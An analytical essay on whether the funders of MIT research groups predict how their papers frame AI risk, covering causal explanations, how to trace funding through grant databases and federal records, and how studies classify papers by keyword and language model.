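# Whether funding source predicts how MIT researchers frame AI risk

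## What is being asked, and which MIT groups it concerns

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) describe the dangers of artificial intelligence in different ways. Some write about human extinction or permanently losing control of machines. Others write about systems that break or that an attacker can fool, and others about the patients, job applicants and workers whom AI harms today. Their funders also differ, and include technology companies, defense agencies, philanthropies concerned with global catastrophe, and civilian sources such as the National Science Foundation. The everyday version of the claim that funding and framing are linked is that researchers say what their funders want to hear.

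The claim that funding source predicts how MIT researchers frame AI risk raises two questions, one about prediction and one about cause. The first is whether knowing who funded an MIT paper helps you guess which danger its introduction describes before you read it. The second is whether the introduction would have been different if someone else had funded the paper.

Invented numbers can show why whether funders predict framing is a separate question from whether they change it. Suppose that 20 in every 100 MIT papers on AI risk present extinction as the danger, and that among papers funded by catastrophe-minded donors the figure is 70 in 100. Then P(framing | funder) is far from P(framing), so the funder predicts the framing rather well. But the donors may not have changed anyone's mind, since they could have chosen researchers who were already worried. A company could also fund researchers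 who worry about extinction and pressure them until their papers framed the risk as everyone else's do. A survey of those papers would find no link between funder and framing, even though the company had changed how the researchers wrote about the risk.

A useful prediction must also be more accurate than one the reader could make without knowing the funder. A lab that studies engineered pandemics will probably write about catastrophe whoever funds it, so knowing its donor adds little.

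No study seems to have tested either question at MIT directly. What exists is indirect: grant records, publications, and the histories of particular groups.

### Three framings

Framing here means the danger that a text presents as the reason its research matters, and the vocabulary it uses for that danger. Framing is separate from what a researcher privately believes, which is much harder to find out.

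Three groups could build the same tool for engineers to look inside a neural network and see how it reaches its answers, yet open their papers in three different ways.

In an existential-risk framing, the danger is human extinction, permanent loss of control or another global catastrophe. A paper with this framing might begin, "We must learn to read these networks before one of them becomes too capable to switch off." *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the field, defines loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Because the category includes other global catastrophes, it also covers a paper about a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus, even though the chatbot does what its user asks.

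In a trustworthy-AI framing, the danger is instead that systems fail, can be attacked or cannot be relied on. Its key words are "robust", "reliable", "explainable" and "assured". With this framing, the same paper would begin, "Operators cannot rely on a network whose errors nobody can foresee."

In a near-term-harm framing, the danger is harm that is already happening, such as discrimination, bad medical decisions, abuse or lost work. A typical opening would be "Hospitals already use networks that miss disease more often in some patients than in others." Lost work fits a little awkwardly because much of what economists write about it is forecast, but it fits better here than under any other framing.

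A single text often frames AI risk in more than one way. The Tegmark AI Safety Group, led by the physicist Max Tegmark at MIT, has used a web page that opens with the question of whether the reader is concerned about humanity losing control of AI, then lists three motivations for the research, which are to diagnose, improve and guarantee "trustworthiness". Anyone who read only the first line would classify the page as existential risk, while anyone who counted key words might well classify it as trustworthy AI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who runs MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, similarly describes his field as AI alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems act on the goals and values of their users and of society, but gives the aim as "safe, beneficial, and trustworthy" deployment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* has the widest range, with a single sentence that runs from discrimination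 and loss of privacy to catastrophic risks. The project needs that breadth because it catalogs more than 1,600 risks from other people's frameworks.

This overlap is in the subject matter as well as the wording. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the donors and organizations that work on extreme AI risk, Campos and Schiff distinguish that community from the older AI ethics movement, which has pressed hardest on bias, transparency, power and inequality. But they also find that people on both sides may worry about privacy, manipulation, misinformation and lost jobs. They list robustness, interpretability and security among the extreme-risk community's main technical subjects, and a trustworthy-AI paper would cover the same ones. A paper's topic is therefore a poor guide to its framing.

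The audience also matters. Tegmark's most sweeping statement of the stakes, that AI will be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, comes from *Max Tegmark*, a profile on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded to reduce the risks of advanced AI. In the profile, he answers the question of why he cares about "AI Existential Safety". That wording makes an existential answer more likely, and he might well describe the stakes differently in an engineering journal.

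### Four explanations of a match

If the match between funder and framing is real, at least four explanations could account for it, and they differ on what must have happened first.

Sponsor influence means that money changes what a researcher studies or says, so the researcher's older papers should frame AI risk differently from the newer ones. The change can come months before the award, because a researcher may rewrite a research summary to win the grant. The relevant date is therefore when the researcher learned that the money was available.

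With funder selection, the sponsor picks researchers who already hold its view, so their framing should look much the same before and after the grant. Fellowships are the most visible case of a funder choosing people. In October 2026, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences named five MIT faculty members to its new cohort, including Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (Moore and Halpern, 2026, *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*). The fellowship can hardly have prompted what those five wrote in the years before it.

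In self-selection, researchers apply to sponsors who already share their view. Their framing comes before the funding, as it does in funder selection, so dates alone cannot separate the two. The full set of applications could, but funders seldom publish it. Under funder selection, people with many views apply and the funder rejects most of them, while under self-selection only people who share the funder's view apply.

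The last explanation is a common cause, most obviously training, that determines both the funder and the framing. A computer scientist who learned the field by working with hospital records will tend to write about patients and to apply to agencies that fund health research, without either habit causing the other. After the training, the grant and the framing can come in either order.

Public events are another common cause of both funding and framing. Campos and Schiff describe the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when prominent figures signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google over the risks, and the heads of the top AI companies signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Over the same period, Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field (renamed Coefficient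 Giving in late 2025), rapidly increased its grants for AI policy. A researcher who took a first grant from such a donor in 2023, and first wrote about extinction that year, may have been reacting to the same news as the donor. In that case, comparing papers from before and after the grant would make the grant appear to have caused the change, unless the comparison also included similar researchers who took no such money.

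The dates show that later grants to Tegmark's MIT group cannot explain why he began to worry about AI. 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work on AI* traces his efforts to a resolution he made on New Year's Day 2015, which led to a conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter on AI. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute the year before, so the worry is probably older than the resolution. Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the institute came in 2015. The later grants might still explain how many students Tegmark could take on, or which problems those students chose.

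These explanations can all be true of one person. A donor may fund a researcher who already agrees with it, and the money may then make that researcher's papers slightly more emphatic.

### What the money might change

Funding could change the topic of research, its vocabulary, its conclusions, or the number of people who do it. People who say that money shapes research often don't specify which of these they mean, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

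Topics are the easiest to trace because sponsors and universities write them into agreements. IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT* describes one example. IBM committed the money that launched the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in 2017, and the lab added quantum computing to its agenda under a new agreement in 2026. This change did not require anyone at MIT to change their opinion about the dangers of AI.

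Vocabulary is easier to change than anything else. A researcher could describe the imaginary tool for looking inside networks as alignment in one proposal and assurance in another without changing the code. Digital Watch's *New MIT research hub targets future of advanced computation* describes the renewed IBM lab's aims as better transparency, reliability and real-world deployment, which is almost entirely trustworthy-AI language. IBM may have wanted those words, but engineers who build systems for customers may talk that way anyway.

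The most serious of the four charges is that money changed a conclusion, and it needs the strongest evidence. The economist Neil Thompson directs FutureTech, an MIT research group whose partners include Google, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Neil Thompson*. In May 2026 he and his colleagues published findings that AI will gradually displace a substantial number of jobs, leaving time for policy and retraining. The finding that displacement will be gradual could suit companies that sell AI, but the finding that it will be substantial is unlikely to, and the partnerships show only that a motive could exist. A better test would be whether economists without such partners reach a different conclusion from the same data.

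Funding can also shift a university's overall picture of AI risk by changing how many people work in each lab, even if no one changes what they write. Suppose a university has ten labs of five researchers each, and two of the labs write about catastrophe. Those two labs have 10 of the 50 researchers, or 20 percent. If a donor pays for ten more researchers in those two labs, the share rises to 20 of 60, or 33 percent.

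This may be the most important route. Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to the field by 2023, and Campos and Schiff list what the money paid for: training for young researchers, conferences, fellowships, academic research and new organizations. They think it is hard to overstate how much this let the donor express its preferences and ideology. Their history of the sector does not count what grantees wrote before and after funding, so it supports the claim about growth much better than any claim about changed minds. Companies can work on a similar scale. The first MIT-IBM lab funded more than 500 students and postdoctoral scholars, according to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*.

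Campos and Schiff also explain how donors in this field try to judge a grant's effect. If Alice wins a grant, its effect is the difference between what happens and what would have happened had she not pursued that research. Bob might have received the money instead, or ten other teams might have found the same result. If Alice would have written the same introduction with anyone's money, the grant did not affect her framing, but the paper might not exist without it.

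The effect of funding is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. People in the field still disagree, for example, about the effect of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped OpenAI speed up AI progress. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy a say in the company's approach to safety. If the effect of such a large and public grant is still disputed, the effect of a professor's summer funding will not be easy to establish either.

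### The groups

The MIT evidence comes mostly from eleven groups and laboratories. They are easiest to understand when sorted by the danger each is best known for writing about, though several write about more than one.

Tegmark's group studies mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network works. He is a professor of physics who spent his first 25 years of research mainly on cosmology and quantum information. MIT's page *Max Tegmark* now lists the physics of intelligence as his main focus. Hadfield-Menell is an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science. His Algorithmic Alignment Group studies how people and AI systems interact, in areas that include recommendation, policy and learning human values.

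Kevin Esvelt approaches catastrophic risk as a biologist. His Sculpting Evolution group develops ways to alter wild populations, such as making mice unable to carry Lyme disease, and he warns that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. MIT granted him tenure effective July 1, 2026, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt Granted Tenure*.

Thompson's FutureTech studies what drives progress in computing and how AI affects the economy. It has more than 110 researchers, has raised over $25 million since 2019, and houses the AI Risk Initiative. Thompson was still publishing from MIT in June 2026, when he and his colleagues reported a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. The group had also forecast job losses in May, so it is hard to give it a single label.

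Aleksander Madry's robustness research studied how to build image classifiers that small, deliberate changes to a picture cannot fool. He is the only person on the list whose main work has clearly moved elsewhere. In 2024 NBC Connecticut reported that he was on leave as director of MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning, and that he had led a team on catastrophic risks at OpenAI before the company reassigned him. He resigned from OpenAI in May 2026 and returned in October, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). The language of his work shifted from deployment to catastrophe as he changed employer, but the models also became far more capable in those years, so the employer is only one possible cause.

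The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab is now the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, which the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and IBM announced on April 29, 2026, in *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*. Member companies help fund the Media Lab, an interdisciplinary laboratory. Esvelt and Tegmark both discussed safety on stage at its 2026 symposium on AI and human life, according to Masters of Scale's *What it means to be raised by AI*.

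Two more groups have military sponsors. Lincoln Laboratory is a defense research center that MIT operates for the federal government. The Air Force accelerator is a joint program in which Air Force personnel work with MIT researchers on AI.

The remaining two groups deal mostly with harm to people today. Marzyeh Ghassemi's group studies how machine learning fails in health care, especially for patients poorly represented in the data. *Hello World* (2025) opened a blog for MIT's AI for Society Group that October, a small sign of recent activity. It was posted under the username mghassem, which fits Ghassemi's name. The labor economists around Daron Acemoglu and David Autor study how automation affects jobs and wages.

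The list mixes different kinds of units, which matters when identifying their funders. Esvelt's group is part of the Media Lab, so it can have its own grants and also benefit from the lab's member companies. The IBM lab paid for students and postdocs who may be listed on another group's web page. Tegmark helped found a nonprofit that funds AI safety research. The "funder" of an MIT group can therefore be any of several parties, which may hold different views of AI.

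## How to find out who funds an MIT group

No public record lists everyone who funds an MIT research group, but until 2025 MIT published something close to one. Its Report of Sponsored Research Activity, known on campus as the Brown Book, showed how much each company, military organization, public agency and nonprofit had spent and which faculty received the money. The finance office deleted the book from its website in early June 2025 and will not publish new issues, according to *Office of the Vice President of Finance removes access* (2025) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. A spokesperson said the change matched typical practice and that MIT still meets federal requirements.

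The loss matters because anyone studying whether funding predicts how researchers frame AI risk needs to know who funded whom. A student activist quoted in The Tech cited a similar comparison for energy, a 2022 report in *Nature Climate Change* that found that university energy centers with fossil fuel funding, including MIT's, wrote more favorably about natural gas than centers less dependent on that funding. The old issues are still in MIT's archives and can help trace a professor's earlier funding, but not this year's.

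An investigator has to piece together a group's current funding from several kinds of record. It makes sense to start with the records that take a few minutes to search and leave going through individual papers until last.

### Philanthropic grant databases

Large philanthropies often publish their individual grants. The Open Philanthropy database lists each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. Two of its MIT entries are for research on AI trends and impacts, one for $2,911,324 in 2023 and the other for $3.6 million in 2025. Both are listed under the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

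The donor's label for a grant is useful because it gives the donor's reason for paying, which most other funding records omit. But an investigator who used the label as evidence of how the researchers frame AI risk would find a perfect match between funder and framing, because both would come from the donor.

Searching the recipient field only for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" can also miss grants to MIT groups. The same database lists a $3.1 million grant for pneumonia diagnostics at MIT's Koch Institute, a cancer research center, under the institute's own name. That grant has nothing to do with AI, but the same search could miss a grant listed under an AI lab's name. The titles of the two AI grants don't include the name of a professor or lab, so the investigator still has to work out which group got the money.

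The larger problem is that companies rarely publish comparable records. Suppose a group receives $1 million from a philanthropy and $3 million from companies under private contracts. Someone relying on public grant databases would conclude that philanthropy pays for all of the group's work, when it pays for a quarter. The philanthropies that worry about catastrophe are among those that publish their grants, so they will tend to look like more important funders of AI research than they are.

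### Working through one grant

A published grant amount can be wrong by a factor of four. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants, many for work on catastrophic risk, to a few wealthy donors, and it keeps a running list of its recommendations. The list includes a $223,000 grant to Max Tegmark's group at MIT from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, dated the second half of 2023. The entry has no footnote, and most people would copy the number without checking it.

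The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) separate page for that grant round lists the amount as $223,000, followed by $1,000,000 in parentheses. According to a footnote, Tallinn had already awarded the group $1 million on his own before the round finished. Because this was more than the round recommended, the fund treated the $223,000 as part of it and intended the group to receive only the $1 million.

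The correct figure is therefore $1,000,000, not the list's $223,000 or the $1,223,000 sum of the two. Any database that copies the list will repeat the $223,000. The list has a similar error for the Topos Institute, a mathematics research group. It shows $4,000 in the same round, but the round's page shows that an earlier grant of $70,000 had replaced that amount.

The $223,000 on the list is the amount the round recommended, so it isn't exactly a mistake. Six recommenders each entered how valuable extra money would be to each applicant, and an algorithm took turns allocating money according to each person's priorities. The recommenders discussed the results and revised their numbers until the last meeting. Donors could also make grants outside the process, as Tallinn did here.

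The $223,000 is what a panel thought the group should get, while the $1 million is what one donor, Tallinn, wanted to give it. Tallinn and Tegmark had both helped found the Future of Life Institute about nine years earlier, so Tallinn would have known Tegmark's views before seeing a grant application. His donation is therefore relevant to whether funders pick people who already agree with them.

The round's page also lists the Future of Life Institute as a donor, but its column for the MIT group shows $0. The grant's listed purpose is "General Support", so the published terms did not tie the money to a topic. If the grant changed what the group studied, it probably did so by paying for more people or through some informal understanding.

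### Federal awards

Federal funding is better documented, though how well varies by agency. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health both run public databases that list each project's lead researcher and include a summary. The summaries are especially useful here because researchers write them before they have results, so they show how applicants described AI risk when asking for money.

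Defense awards are harder to trace to a person. Each year MIT publishes an audited list of its federal awards that gives the agency, contract number, project name and amount spent, but no researchers' names. In fiscal 2025 (July 2024 through June 2025), the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for $108,974 of work on a project called "Guaranteed Robust Artificial Intelligence", and the Navy paid for $230,186 of work on "Fairness on Online Platforms".

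The DARPA title is what most people would expect from a defense agency, but the Navy title sounds like research on near-term harm, so military funding doesn't always go with the vocabulary of robustness. A title is still weak evidence of how the resulting papers frame AI risk.

The amounts can also mislead, because they show what MIT spent during the year, which may be far less than the whole award. DARPA's project on the reasoning capacities of large language models is listed at only $8,168, perhaps because the work had barely begun. A few projects have negative amounts, presumably accounting corrections.

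The contract number is the most useful column in MIT's list. Researchers usually quote it when they thank an agency in a paper, so an investigator can look it up in the list and link a named author to a named project. Neither the paper nor the list contains that link on its own.

### MIT's own figures

MIT no longer publishes sponsors by professor, but it does publish totals. Comparing a group's apparent funding mix with these totals shows whether that mix is unusual for the university. The table groups MIT's figures for campus research in fiscal 2025.

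| Primary sponsor | Spending (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | $128.7 | 14.4% |
| Other federal agencies | $442.4 | 49.6% |
| Industry | $159.4 | 17.9% |
| Foundations and other nonprofits | $109.7 | 12.3% |
| State, local and foreign governments | $27.8 | 3.1% |
| MIT itself | $23.9 | 2.7% |
| Total | $891.9 | 100% |

The Department of Health and Human Services is the largest sponsor, at 22.0 percent. The Department of Energy and the NSF each account for 10.5 percent, and NASA for 4.3 percent. Industry spends about 50 percent more than all foundations and nonprofits combined, though grant databases can give the impression that its share is smaller.

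These totals cover every subject, from cancer biology to fusion, and MIT does not report AI separately. The health department's 22 percent share is large mainly because MIT does a lot of biomedical research, so it may not apply to an AI lab.

These figures also cover only the campus, and MIT's definitions of financial terms exclude Lincoln Laboratory from "campus". Lincoln brought in $1,476.1 million of sponsored support in fiscal 2025, compared with the campus's $917.9 million, according to MIT's *Operating Financials*. If nearly all of Lincoln's money is for defense, then defense pays for about two-thirds of research at the two combined, compared with 14 percent on campus. Either figure could be called MIT's defense share, so an argument about military influence can depend on which one someone uses.

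Gifts are another gap. MIT records research money that arrives as a gift under contributions, not research revenue. Some of it may still appear in the table above once a lab spends it, because gifts are one of the adjustments MIT makes between research spending and research revenue. But nobody outside MIT can tell how much, or which lab spent it. MIT received $681.6 million in gifts and pledge payments in fiscal 2025, including $398.4 million for research and education programs. Corporations gave $120.6 million of the total, about three-quarters of what industry spent on sponsored research that year.

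Consortium fees are also hard to trace. Several companies pay to join a program, and MIT researchers compete for the money. MIT reported that nearly 250 faculty members responded when its Generative AI Impact Consortium called for proposals. The industry members of another MIT initiative pay for small early-stage projects that researchers propose. A professor who wins such a grant may thank the program in a paper without naming any of the companies that fund it.

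Old pages can also mislead. MIT's *Research Expenditures* page, which has figures for fiscal 2020, lists industry as the largest sponsor at 23 percent and defense at 17 percent. Since then, industry's spending has fallen from $174.4 million to $159.4 million while the total has grown.

Even the 2025 shares are going out of date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that federally funded research on campus had dropped by more than 20 percent in a year, and all campus research by 10 percent. If those declines apply to the shares in the table, the federal share would fall from 64 percent to about 57 percent. MIT has found other money for some labs and is looking for more, especially from industry and philanthropy. Many groups may now be changing funders for reasons unrelated to their views on AI, which matters when comparing papers from before and after a grant.

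### CVs

A professor's CV is often the quickest way to find several of their funders. Researchers have used CVs to survey the funding of computer science faculty, including MIT's. A good CV lists grants with dates and amounts. It may also include fellowships, consulting work and past employers, which grant databases leave out. Lab websites sometimes have a similar list.

Each professor decides what to put in a CV. One may list every award since graduate school while another lists only prizes. Gifts from companies are easy to leave out, as are old grants and money that went to a student. A CV with no corporate grants is therefore weak evidence that the professor has none. Still, an investigator can compare versions from different years, found in a web archive for example, to narrow down when a sponsor first appeared.

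### Funding acknowledgements

A paper's funding acknowledgement, the note in which its authors thank whoever paid for the work, comes closest to the record we need because it links money to the text whose framing we are studying. All the other records link money to a university, a project or a person.

For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues (2025) collected 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. They took the funders' names from Scopus, a database of academic publications that extracts them mostly from acknowledgements, and sorted them by checking the common ones by hand and matching the rest with software. About 10 percent of the papers named industry funding, 51 percent named only public or nonprofit funding, and the remaining 40 percent or so named no funder.

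The figures for named funding are lower bounds because authors sometimes fail to disclose a funder. Companies also help in ways that may never appear as funding, such as giving researchers computing power, data, expertise or access to models. So at most 40 percent of papers, the share that name no funder, had none. An investigator should record those papers as "unknown", not "unfunded".

Authors may not leave out funders at random. A researcher who writes about extinction may be glad to thank a donor who worries about the same thing, but not think to mention free computing time from a company that sells AI. Enough such omissions could make any link between funder and framing look stronger than it is, whereas random omissions would mostly make it harder to see.

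The study's funder categories are also too broad for this question. Gnewuch and Ruas put all public and nonprofit funders in one group, which combines the Navy and the NSF with a philanthropy worried about human extinction. The sample leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the database did not include it, and it ends in 2022, just as ChatGPT was changing how people talked about AI risk.

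The study measured citations, not framing. The median paper with industry funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or nonprofit funding and 10 for those that named no funder. Citation counts partly reflect which papers other researchers notice, but a heavily cited paper could have any framing.

Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citation count, and say that funding accounts for 13.3 percent of the variation. But the usual measure of variation explained is the square of the correlation, which here is about 1.8 percent. In a sample of nearly 50,000 papers, a correlation can be highly statistically significant and still be little help in predicting anything about a single paper.

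### Money that passes through other hands

Some of the remaining mistakes come from money that passes through another organization on its way to MIT. In December 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $612,470 to support MIT AI Alignment, a student group that researches the risks of advanced AI. The recipient was the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has supplied much of the money for Open Philanthropy's grants. A search for grants to MIT would miss this one, although its title mentions MIT.

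Later grants to the same intermediary are harder to interpret. For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $340,000 from Tallinn and $156,000 from Moskovitz for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, but no MIT recipient. The $496,000 is general support, so some of it may help MIT students and some may not. Counting all or none of it as MIT funding would therefore be wrong.

Universities also act as intermediaries. In MIT's own example, the Department of Defense gives money to the University of Connecticut, which passes some of it on to MIT. MIT calls the department the prime sponsor and Connecticut the direct sponsor. An investigator studying influence would usually want to identify the prime sponsor, but should also note the direct sponsor, since it may have chosen the MIT researcher.

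### Pooled funds

When several donors pool their money, it may be impossible to say which of them funded a given paper. The British government's AI Security Institute, for example, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research. In *The Alignment Project*, the institute lists 16 backers, including British, Canadian and Australian public bodies; OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences.

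The project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026 and had £27 million in total. At least one grant involves MIT. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* features three projects, one of which is led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues. They plan to apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling advanced AI.

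Morris's funder should be classified as "mixed" unless the project publishes which backer paid for which grant. OpenAI put in £5.6 million, about 21 percent of the total, but this doesn't mean it paid for a fifth of his grant, because some of the money clearly wasn't pooled. The Canadian research institute CIFAR, for example, committed $1 million to the program alongside four new Canadian projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Classifying Morris's funder as "government" because a British agency runs the fund would hide the companies' contributions, and "industry" would be even less accurate.

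The amounts are a less likely source of error. OpenAI announced its contribution as $7.5 million, which appears to be the same £5.6 million in another currency, so someone building a database from press releases could easily count it twice. OpenAI also said that Renaissance Philanthropy was helping to administer the money. Renaissance Philanthropy is one of the 16 backers, so the same money might also be recorded as philanthropy.

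Pooled funds can be more transparent than this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, lists a separate amount for each donor in its 2026 round.

### Gifts that reach everyone

The largest gift to computing at MIT hardly helps explain why researchers there disagree. In 2018 the financier Stephen Schwarzman gave the university $350 million, the lead gift toward a $1 billion effort to create a college of computing and bring AI into departments across campus. Di Mento reports in *Can a $350 Million Gift Change AI's Trajectory?* that trips to China had made Schwarzman worry about Chinese dominance of AI. He was also concerned about ethics, jobs, the economy and national security.

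If the gift supports every MIT group, knowing that a group benefits from it does not help predict whether the group's papers open with extinction, unreliable systems or unfair hiring. In the notation used earlier, P(framing | gift) equals P(framing). Comparing MIT groups therefore cannot detect the gift's effect, even if that effect is large.

Schwarzman's gift could still have changed the university as a whole. To find out, someone would have to compare MIT with similar universities that received no such gift, or compare departments that gained many new positions from it with departments that gained few. It is also unclear which framing to look for, because Schwarzman had many different worries.

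## How to classify the way a paper frames AI risk

The comparison requires a record of who paid for each paper and a label for how the paper frames AI risk. The label has to come from the paper itself, not from the funder's description of the grant. Whoever assigns the labels must decide which text to read, which categories to use, and whether people, a keyword search or a language model will do the sorting.

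### Which text to read

Researchers write grant proposals to answer a sponsor's call, so proposals often repeat the call's vocabulary. If a defense agency asks for "assured" systems, applicants will promise assurance. Proposals could therefore show a strong link between funder and framing even if the resulting papers showed none. A university's communications office often drafts the press releases, and it may add a danger that the researchers never mentioned or leave out one that they did.

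The introduction is the best place to look for a paper's framing, since authors usually explain there why the work matters. But introductions run from a few paragraphs to several pages, and extracting thousands of them is tedious. Abstracts are short and easy to collect. Silva (2026) gathered 69,344 conference papers for *Whose Safety?*, a study of how AI research treats anti-Black racism, and only 54 lacked a usable abstract.

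An abstract can leave out harms that the full paper describes. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Marzyeh Ghassemi's group at MIT, compares language models with physicians at deciding which patients need care. The abstract presents the comparison as a question of "reliability". The paper explains only near the end that bad advice would mean unnecessary visits and tests for some patients and delayed care for others. A coder who read the whole paper would therefore find more near-term harm in it than one who read only the abstract.

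What authors choose to put first is part of their framing, so an abstract is useful evidence even if the introduction would get a different label. A sensible plan is to code every paper's abstract, then code the introductions of a random subset and see how often the label changes. Funding proposals are still worth keeping because they can show whether a researcher changes vocabulary from one sponsor to the next.

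### Counting keywords

The most useful worked example is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which studies whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers form separate communities. It describes safety research as centered on highly capable or deceptive systems and existential risk, and ethics research as centered on present harms and social bias. These descriptions are close to the existential-risk and near-term-harm framings.

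The initial set contained 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The keywords used to filter it came from surveys of AI safety and AI ethics: 114 for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 for ethics, such as "disparate impact" and "predictive policing". Keeping only papers with at least one keyword left 11,831.

When Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labeled by hand, the search found 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41 and 56 percent. So they gave the title and abstract of each remaining paper to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether its main contribution was to safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers.

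They then gave each paper a score:

score = safety matches / (safety matches + ethics matches)

A paper with six safety matches and two ethics matches scores 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. A paper that scores 1 is "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is "pure" ethics, and anything in between is "mixed". A paper with 19 safety matches and one ethics match is therefore mixed, with a score of 0.95, while a paper with only one keyword match is always pure.

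By this measure, 44.6 percent of the papers were pure safety, 45.9 percent pure ethics and 9.5 percent mixed. But when Roytburg and Miller combined the scores of each person's papers, 51 percent of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers were classified as mixed.

The two results are compatible because one stray keyword in one paper is enough to classify an author as mixed. If each paper independently has a 9.5 percent chance of being mixed, an author with five papers has a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.905⁵) of having at least one mixed paper. The 51 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that half of these researchers care about both sets of problems.

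It is better to label papers than people, because a researcher's affiliation can be misleading. The name of MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group might lead a coder to expect papers about existential risk. The group's 2025 list includes papers on deepfake abuse, the unreliability of tests for cultural alignment, and attacks that tamper with models. None of the eight titles on that list mentions extinction or loss of control.

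Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. With two camps of about equal size, chance would give roughly 50 percent, so the divide is real. But the figure probably doesn't describe all the authors. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed inside the camp. The overall figure follows exactly from the other two if every collaboration was between people labeled safety or ethics, so they seem to have left out the mixed authors, who were half of the total, or assigned each of them to a camp. The result still matters at MIT, because researchers may pick up a framing from their co-authors rather than from a sponsor.

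### What two categories miss

The biggest problem with using this method at MIT is that it has no category for trustworthy AI. Roytburg and Miller's keyword list splits that vocabulary between safety and ethics. It counts "AI robustness", "explainability", "AI transparency", "formal verification" and even "testing" as safety, but "trustworthy AI" and plain "transparency" as ethics. An abstract containing the phrase "trustworthy AI through explainability" would have one match in each category and score 0.5, so it would appear to combine safety and ethics even though its authors may not work in either field.

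Words such as "robustness" also count as safety, whatever danger the author has in mind. "Robustness" adds the same amount to the safety score of a paper about scanners that miss tumors, one about drones that an enemy can fool, and one about a superintelligent system that escapes its safeguards, though the three papers frame risk differently. The language model doesn't correct this, because its instructions also define safety as making advanced systems robust and reliable, and the final score comes from the keywords anyway.

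Silva's study gives an idea of how much difference the missing category makes. It also used language models to sort papers, but it put reliability and explainability in a class of their own and reserved "safety" for problems such as misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. The two studies had 4,317 papers in common, including 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had labeled safety. Silva's first screening put them in these classes:

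| Silva's class | Share of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers |
|---|---|
| General machine learning | 32.1% |
| Reliability and explainability | 31.0% |
| Safety | 27.3% |
| Ethics | 9.6% |

Under Silva's definitions, an investigator who treated papers labeled "safety" as papers about existential risk would misclassify nearly three-quarters of them. The "ethics" label was much more reliable, with 81.1 percent of the papers that carried it still classified as ethics.

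Even 27.3 percent is probably too high an estimate of existential-risk framing, because Silva's classes still depend largely on a paper's topic. Research on how small experimental networks represent information counts as safety research even if its authors never mention a catastrophe. Of the papers Silva finally confirmed as safety research, 37 percent described no harm in their abstracts.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *AI Safety for Everyone* by reading papers instead of counting words. They sorted 383 safety papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data and corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior by AI systems, and it included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that most of this work continues older traditions of engineering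 safety, such as aviation safety, and that people can be committed to AI safety without worrying about extinction.

The review's proportions are less convincing than its general point, that the word "safety" is an unreliable sign of an existential-risk framing. Its search terms were words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to find many papers on robustness. It left out online forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss existential risk at length, and its search ended in November 2023. But a modest number of papers with other motives is enough to support the general point, and the review found hundreds.

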